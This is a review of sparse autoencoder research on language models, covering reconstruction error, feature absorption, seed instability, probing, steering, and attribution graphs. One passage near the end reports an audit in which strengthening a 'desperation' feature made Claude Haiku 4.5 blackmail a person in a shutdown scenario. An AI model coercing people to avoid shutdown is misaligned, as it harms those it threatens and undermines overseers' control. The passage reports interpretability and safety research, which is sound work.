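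Matching pursuit still uses the directions but chooses them one at a time, each to fit what remains after the earlier ones. It did better than an ordinary TopK encoder in Vompa's test on Qwen3-4B. In 2025, Costa and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder around this method, and Bhalla and colleagues describe that autoencoder as a way to learn hierarchies of concepts.

Suppose twelve feature directions are spaced 30 degrees apart around the circle and the activation is a point at 10 degrees. Matching pursuit first chooses the direction at 0 degrees, with a strength of 0.98. The remainder points exactly towards 90 degrees, so the method adds that direction with a strength of 0.17, which brings the error to zero. The neighbouring directions at 0 and 30 degrees would also have rebuilt the point exactly, with strengths of 0.68 and 0.35. The strengths are now accurate, but each feature is still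 a single direction, and which features are active depends on the encoder as well as on the activation.

Bilinear autoencoders replace the directions with quadratic functions. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) compute each feature's strength from products of pairs of entries in the activation, and train the autoencoder to rebuild all such products instead of the activation. Suppose a circle of radius 1 lies in the first two dimensions. The function x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at every point on the circle and 0 when the circle is absent, so one quadratic feature can detect the whole circle, while ordinary features would need several directions.

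Researchers can also use the feature's weights to find the plane the circle lies in, without any example texts, and then project activations onto that plane to see the shape. Dooms and Gauderis used this method to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and an off-centre triangle for different senses of "new". Other features, such as one for negated verbs, looked like ordinary directions.

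A follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to the language model Qwen 3.5. It responds to Bhalla and colleagues' call for methods that treat shapes as basic units. Features that combine several squared directions gave a lower reconstruction error than features with only one, which suggests that multidimensional structures are common. One example is a feature for places in the United States, whose activations form several clusters by meaning. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues picked this and the other main examples by hand. The lower error also does not show that the model uses the same quadratic functions.

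They also prove that a quadratic feature is active on exponentially fewer random inputs than an ordinary one, but the comparison is uneven because it applies the same threshold to a number between 0 and 1 and to its square, which is smaller. With equivalent thresholds, the quadratic feature would be active twice as often, because it responds equally to a direction and its opposite.

A more basic difficulty with bilinear autoencoders is that squaring an activation mixes features that the model adds together. If an activation is a + b, squaring it produces not only the products of a and b with themselves but also the product of a with b. Fifty active features form 1,225 such pairs, so a short sum of features can have a much longer description in terms of products. Bilinear autoencoders should therefore work best where few features are active or where certain features regularly occur together.

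Dooms and colleagues found that versions of their autoencoder with different constraints learned different features but recovered the same subspace. Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary sparse autoencoders. Individual features matched poorly from one autoencoder to another, but each autoencoder's features together described each shape in much the same way.

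## What sparse autoencoders leave out and how stable their features are

A dictionary can describe some curves well and still miss other information that the model uses. To measure what is missing, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and usually report the share of the loss recovered, which is 100% if the loss stays the same and 0% if it rises as much as it would if the activations were deleted.

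### How much performance the model loses

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, report this measure for autoencoders of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 40 features are active on each token.

| Dictionary size | Squared error | Loss recovered, compared with setting the activation to zero | Loss recovered, compared with using the average activation |
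|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

A score of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which severely damages the model. If zeroing the layer raises the loss from 3 to 10, the missing 2% is an increase of 0.14, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 13% on average. Rare failures also barely change the average. For instance, an autoencoder that missed the character count in Haiku could still score well, because the model needs the count mainly for newlines.

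Researchers also report variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. This measure counts errors in all directions equally, although the model's output depends on some directions far more than others. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B that explained 86.4% of the variance. The reconstruction errors moved the model's predictions about three times as far as random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee reported ratios of 2 to 4.5 in 2024.

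Random errors are a weak baseline because most random directions have little effect on the output. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes follow-up studies that instead used errors pointing along the difference between two real activations. Autoencoder errors were about as harmful as these, which is still more harmful than the variance explained suggests.

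### Linear and nonlinear error

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed sparsity the error was close to

An^(−α) + B,

where n is the dictionary size and B is a floor that more features do not remove. They speculated that the floor comes from parts of the activations with less sparse structure, such as noise. Zaher and colleagues fitted the same formula at three layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The floor was higher in layers with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension, though six layers are too few to settle the cause.

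Engels and colleagues divided the reconstruction error e for an activation x into two parts. They fitted a matrix M on 150,000 activations to make Mx as close as possible to e on average, and tested it on 97,000 others. They called Mx the linear error and the remainder, e − Mx, the nonlinear error. They used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear part accounted for 15 to 72% of the variation in the error, and the share was smaller for larger dictionaries.

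Features missing from the dictionary would produce linear error. Suppose the dictionary lacks one feature, whose direction d is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then d multiplied by the feature's strength, which is the dot product of d and x, so the error is a linear function of x. Linear error should shrink as the dictionary grows, and it did. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, however, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, with about 60 features active per token. In layer 20 of the 9B model, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in an autoencoder with 16,000 features.

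It is tempting to take the nonlinear error as evidence of nonlinear features in the model. But "linear" here describes how the error depends on the activation, and the two questions can have opposite answers:

- Suppose a feature lies on a circle in its own plane, perpendicular to everything else. If the dictionary misses it completely, the error is the activation's projection onto that plane, which is entirely linear even though the feature is curved. If ten evenly spaced directions cover the circle and one is active at a time, only about 3% of the remaining error is linear.
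- Suppose a feature is a single direction and its strength varies, but the encoder subtracts 0.2 from every strength. The error is then 0.2 for all strengths above 0.2 and zero when the feature is absent. This is nonlinear, although the fault lies entirely in the autoencoder.

Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear part of the error consists mostly of the autoencoder's own mistakes. To check this, they passed reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, through the autoencoder again as if they were new activations. They added noise to the input to simulate structure the dictionary cannot represent, and noise to the output to simulate the autoencoder's mistakes. The estimated nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. But random noise is a poor substitute for a curved feature, and the method did not work properly on artificial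 activations made from random directions.

Their other experiments narrow down the causes of the nonlinear error. It was smaller when more features could be active, so the limit on active features seems to contribute. A better encoder, using the same dictionary and the same number of active features, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so simple encoding mistakes explain little of it. The cause could be poorly chosen directions, or structure that no sum of a few directions fits well, such as curves or noise.

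Both parts of the error increased the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's performance. The experiments do not establish that the model has nonlinear features. Applying the same split to artificial activations with known curves, like those Bhalla and colleagues built, would show how much nonlinear error the curves produce.

### Interactions between features

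Claflin proposes that the error contains information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" and "birthday" together suggest joy, while "surprise" and "diagnosis" suggest anxiety. Claflin trained a second model to predict the error from the feature strengths f. Its prediction has a linear part, which is a weighted sum of the strengths, and an interaction part, which depends on the products fᵢfⱼ for pairs of features. With 50,000 features there are 1.25 billion pairs, so the model learns 300 numbers for each feature and derives each pair's weight from them.

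The second model removed 23.4% of the error on new text. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the interactions 4.5%. A linear correction from the same active features is equivalent to changing the decoder's directions, so it should not improve a fully trained autoencoder. The reconstruction in this test used only the 250 strongest features, and some of the correction may have restored the features left out.

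Claflin then trained all the parts together, which reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% and the distortion of the model's predictions by 51.9%. The interactions alone reduced the distortion by 8.6%.

Even this improvement does not show that the model encodes interactions, because a product term can also correct the autoencoder's errors on ordinary feature directions that simply add. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to each other, an encoder gives two active features strengths of 0.5 when both should be 1. Adding 2f₁f₂(d₁ + d₂) to the reconstruction corrects this exactly and adds nothing when only one feature is active.

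Claflin also changed the activity of one interaction feature and found that its effects on formal and emotional words were not additive (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because Claflin had chosen that feature from 7,500 for its strong response to the same two properties.

### Splitting and absorption

Even the features a dictionary contains may not be the model's own units. In larger dictionaries, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. For instance, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find and combine all the pieces.

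Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a more serious problem. One feature of a 16,000-feature autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to represent words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses or false alarms. But the feature does not activate on the word "short".

A different feature, active on "short" and its variants, carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature is about five times as strong on this word, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model's ability to name the word's first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature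 no longer had a significant effect.

They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose s is the direction for "starts with S", t is a perpendicular direction for everything else about "short", and both have strength 1 on that word. There are two ways to rebuild the activation s + t exactly:

| | Active features | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features for s and t | 2 | 2 |
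| One feature in the direction of s + t | 1 | 1.41 |

The combined feature has a lower penalty by both measures. The encoder can keep the S feature inactive on "short" by using the direction s − t, which gives 1 for other words starting with S and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, even though every feature was linear and sparse. Peng and colleagues' first recovery theorem excludes such pairs.

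Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly activates in their place. However, they tested first-letter features, which are especially prone to absorption because every word determines its first letter. Features that are more loosely related may show less absorption.

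### Features that break down into other features

The same incentive can merge features that are independent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and two of them are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser but doesn't show that colour and shape are independent.

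Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It described each one as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

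However, the parts explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. The result therefore shows that many features share components, but not that the Einstein feature is just the sum of its parts. The rest of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein, and the model could still use the whole direction as one unit.

Larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues added features from a 1,536-feature dictionary to one with 768. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the reconstruction error, while those with a close match usually increased it by counting the same information twice. A feature for the phrase "make sure" was one of 657 without a close match. No dictionary size was ideal, because the smaller ones were incomplete and the largest contained combinations that researchers could divide further.

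### How the set of active features changes with context

If an activation is a sum of independent features, adding a property to a description should add features and leave the existing ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with pairs such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and autoencoders for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Adding adjectives typically turned off 20 to 60% of the features active on the noun, and the share grew with each extra adjective.

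Some of this change is legitimate, because the noun follows an article in one sentence and an adjective in the other, so features for grammar or for the previous word should differ. The measure also ignores activation strength, so losing a weak feature that drops just below its threshold counts as much as losing a strong one. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had represented the information and may already have used it. About 80% of these had encoder values close to zero at the noun, so they had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

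Absorption could explain part of the loss, since a feature for yellow shovels might replace the one for shovels. But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. Rewording the sentence without changing its grammar or meaning would show how many features disappear for reasons unrelated to the added property.

### Features that depend on the random seed

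A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the seed, then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

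When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. For autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no match in any of eight others. The unshared features were usually rarer and harder to describe, but some had clear meanings, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features that another would find.

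Feature stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared the results with those from other types. They compared only decoder directions, also with a threshold of 0.7.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Features that recur in at least 95% of runs | Features that recur in at most 5% |
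|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable features are less important than the stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and many respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

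Stability is useful evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of features could still score well. But a stable feature is not necessarily the right unit of analysis, because the sparsity penalty encourages absorption in every run. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in L1 autoencoders, the most stable type in the table.

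### Whether different dictionaries can be equally valid

One reply is that the features can change while the description they give stays the same. If a concept spans several dimensions, many sets of directions can cover it equally well, and each training run may find a different set. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect features to depend on the seed.

This cannot explain the mismatches for a simple circle. If a dictionary covers a circle with four or more evenly spaced directions, rotating them leaves each old direction within 45 degrees of a new one, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. Every decoder direction would then count as recurring. The explanation works better in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, the positive and negative directions along each axis can rebuild any point exactly, and so can a rotated copy of them, but a rotated direction's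 closest match among the originals can have a similarity of only 0.41.

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that autoencoders can recover similar subspaces across runs even when the individual features differ. They trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in almost every run. Those in the plane had a recurrence rate of only about 25%, although the autoencoders recovered the plane to some extent. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same subspace.

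However, that subspace is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the whole residual stream. Two subspaces of that size must overlap considerably, so the agreement is little evidence about any particular concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial example does not prove that all unstable features arise this way.

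A better test would use a variable with known values, such as temperature or the character count. Researchers could train autoencoders with different seeds and find the group of features that represents the variable in each one. If the groups are equally valid tilings, they should reconstruct nearly the same point for every value, even if their individual directions differ. Substituting either reconstruction into the model should also have the same effect on its output. If one group reconstructs part of the range poorly, or the two reconstructions lead to different outputs, at least one autoencoder has left something out.

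Bhalla and colleagues have done part of the first comparison and found that different autoencoders described their shapes in much the same way. They have not done the second. Even if the groups passed both tests, the reproducible unit would be the whole shape, and the individual directions would still depend partly on chance during training.

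## How sparse autoencoder features perform in practical tests

A dictionary that leaves information out and depends on the random seed could still be useful. Several groups have tried sparse autoencoder features on tasks with a measurable result, such as recognising harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. They compared the features with simpler methods, such as linear probes and prompting.

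### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They combined some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They also turned some dangerous-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

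The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. They expected the autoencoder to help most on this unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which can use any pattern that separates the training examples.

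The results were the opposite of what the researchers expected. The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, so it almost always gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could fully separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training examples. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features were nearly perfect on data like the training set but clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

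Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction error contained information useful mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on data like the training set, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data, where the probes ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly instead of about one in 1,000.

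Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The team still made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because other groups had found similar results on other tasks.

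### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

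With so many methods, a new one can easily look good by chance. If ten probes all have a true AUC of 0.90 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.01, the highest measured AUC will be about 0.915 on average. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without them.

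With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by providing as few as two training examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or randomly flipping up to half of the training labels. The autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also did worse overall than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data.

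In one of those eight tasks, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" in sentences in a different language from the ones it was trained on. One of the probe's eight features responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024, so the probe had picked up an accidental pattern. The researchers had hoped that using features would prevent this.

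The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the researchers were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results". The improvements disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative to compare against.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering tests whether a feature can change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published labels for Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a candidate feature in the dictionary.

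Wu and colleagues used each method to make the model include a concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for using the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text.

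Most of the alternatives to the autoencoder learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them with the concept and half without:

- **Difference in means** subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as a direction.
- **ReFT-r1**, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it.
- **LoRA** fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights.
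- **Prompting** needs no training. Another language model writes an instruction to include the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen from the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
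| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Choosing the feature that best separated the labelled examples raised the sparse autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the published labels were often a poor guide to which feature detects a concept. Even then, it detected concepts little better than a classifier that only counts words, and its steering did not improve. The linear probe also had one of the best detection scores but the worst steering score in the table, so a direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one for producing it.

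In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly affect the output. When Arad and colleagues greatly strengthened a feature active on the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Strengthening a feature that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

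To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues strengthened each feature on a neutral text and measured how much more likely its associated tokens became. They kept only the features with the largest effects and repeated the AxBench test on the 9B model. The steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting had scored about 1.07.

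Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the scores Wu and colleagues reported, which were lower than the scores Arad and colleagues got without selection. Relative to their own scores, selecting features improved results by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2. Selection also removed the concepts whose features had weak effects, while the scores for LoRA and prompting include every concept.

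Better labels also seem to help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, the best-matched features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Some of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, because the study used different concepts from AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench labels.

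### Interpretability scores for random networks

A feature with a high automatic interpretability score has a short description that predicts well where the feature is active, but the feature may not represent something the network has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they randomised every weight, in another they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word no longer had a consistent embedding.

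In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. Several measures of reconstruction quality were also similar for trained and random weights.

A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Features like these are easy to describe, but the network needs no training to have them. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

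Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not enough evidence that autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, though they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing meaningful. Stability across training runs may be a better sign, since it fell sharply in a random version of GPT-2.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they restricted either the features' directions or their patterns of activity to random values.

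| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that training has found meaningful directions.

### Why a clear feature may have no clear effect

Even a feature that represents something the model has learned may not affect the behaviour a researcher is studying. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note for Anthropic, gives an example with the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Two features of a cross-layer transcoder were active on this prompt. Both were active on similar texts about green and directly promoted tokens for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

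The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The effective one was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

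Goel and colleagues measured these connections with virtual weights, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 when given the texts that activated each feature and the tokens the feature promoted. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

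A feature's effect can also vary from one text to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of autoencoder. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always has the same kind of effect, these changes should point in roughly the same direction.

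One group of features came from tasks that the model can solve only by using the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule. The model relies on these features. In one task, where the prompt assigned a label to each set of trigger words, removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. But of the 239 features selected across all the tasks and autoencoders (counting a feature once for each task it was selected for), only three had effects in a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues explain that the effects vary because a feature involved in copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

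The second group came from a test of whether changing certain features changes the country that the model associates with a city. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction, and about 19% had effects with some simpler pattern in a few dimensions. But the selection method was broad. For one autoencoder, it included about a fifth of the dictionary, so many of these features may have little to do with countries.

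### What the failures imply about linear features

Poor results in these tests are evidence of the limits of sparse autoencoders, but they do not show that the model's own features are nonlinear. In the test on harmful intent, a linear probe succeeded where the autoencoder features did not, so information about harmful intent was available along a single direction, even if that direction combines many of the model's features.

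The steering results support a similar conclusion. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction for each concept, but its average score was more than three times that of the autoencoder features. Better steering directions often exist, but either the autoencoder lacks them or the researchers did not select them. Curved representations could explain some of the remaining gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting, since adding a fixed vector can move an activation off its curve.

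The varying effects that Hoang and colleagues found are also compatible with linear features. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same direction at layer 12, but the effect on the output varies because later layers process the result together with the rest of the context.

None of these tests provides evidence for nonlinear features in a language model comparable to the onion representations in small recurrent networks.

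### Finding things nobody thought to look for

A supervised probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, which is why *Position* (2025) recommends using them to discover unknown concepts. In the line-break study, for example, features led the researchers to separate two variables that their probes had mixed.

While preparing their test on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder.

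Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar use for the features. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, many of which were wrong. They could also find such problems without an autoencoder, for example by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages where it responds most strongly. This method requires labels for the original task, but not for the unexpected pattern.

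Researchers auditing a model search its conversations for worrying behaviour, and the number of active features makes this hard. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 feature activations to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic Fellows Program*, instead averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. They tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with about a million conversations.

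In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new autoencoder's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is more useful to an auditor.

Der and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which kind of feature better described the whole turn, and it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten using the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identify specific words. These preliminary results suggest that averaged features give a better overview but lose detail. It would also be useful to compare the features with a language model's direct summary of the conversation.

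Goel and colleagues came closer to testing a discovery in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. They examined several features related to desperation in a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail when strengthened, but not that it would do so at its natural strength.

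## How much of a computation feature tracing explains

To explain an output, researchers need to know which features are active and how they influence each other. They trace this influence with attribution graphs, which Gurnee and colleagues used to begin investigating the line-break mechanism.

### Standards for a complete explanation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into four steps: splitting the network into components, describing each one, working out how they interact, and checking the result. It refers readers to a survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025), for the thinking behind these steps. An explanation can fail at any step, so it has to meet several standards.

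| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| It reproduces the outputs | Run the explanation in place of the model and compare the predicted tokens |
| It leaves no unexplained remainder | Delete everything it does not mention and see whether the output stays the same |
| It holds on new inputs | Use it to predict the output for a text that played no part in building it |
| It covers how features are computed as well as which are active | Change one feature and predict which later ones change |
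| It is short enough to understand | Ask a person to work out an answer from it by hand |

An explanation can meet the first standard but not the last. For example, a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 gives the right answer to each of those problems. The method schools teach needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it also works for longer numbers. A complete list of a model's weights is a more extreme example. It meets the first four standards perfectly, because it is the model, but nobody can understand it.

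### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They do not trace the original model directly. They build a substitute with more understandable parts, in five steps:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several layers, to predict the output of every MLP in the model. Running the model with these predictions instead of its MLPs gives the replacement model.
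2. **Fix the attention patterns.** For a chosen prompt, they copy the attention weights from a normal run of the original model and treat them as constants. They do the same with the scaling factors from normalisation.
3. **Add error terms.** At each layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. **Calculate the connections.** With attention fixed, each feature's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a weight that is constant for this prompt.
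5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the most important connections between them. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 connections.

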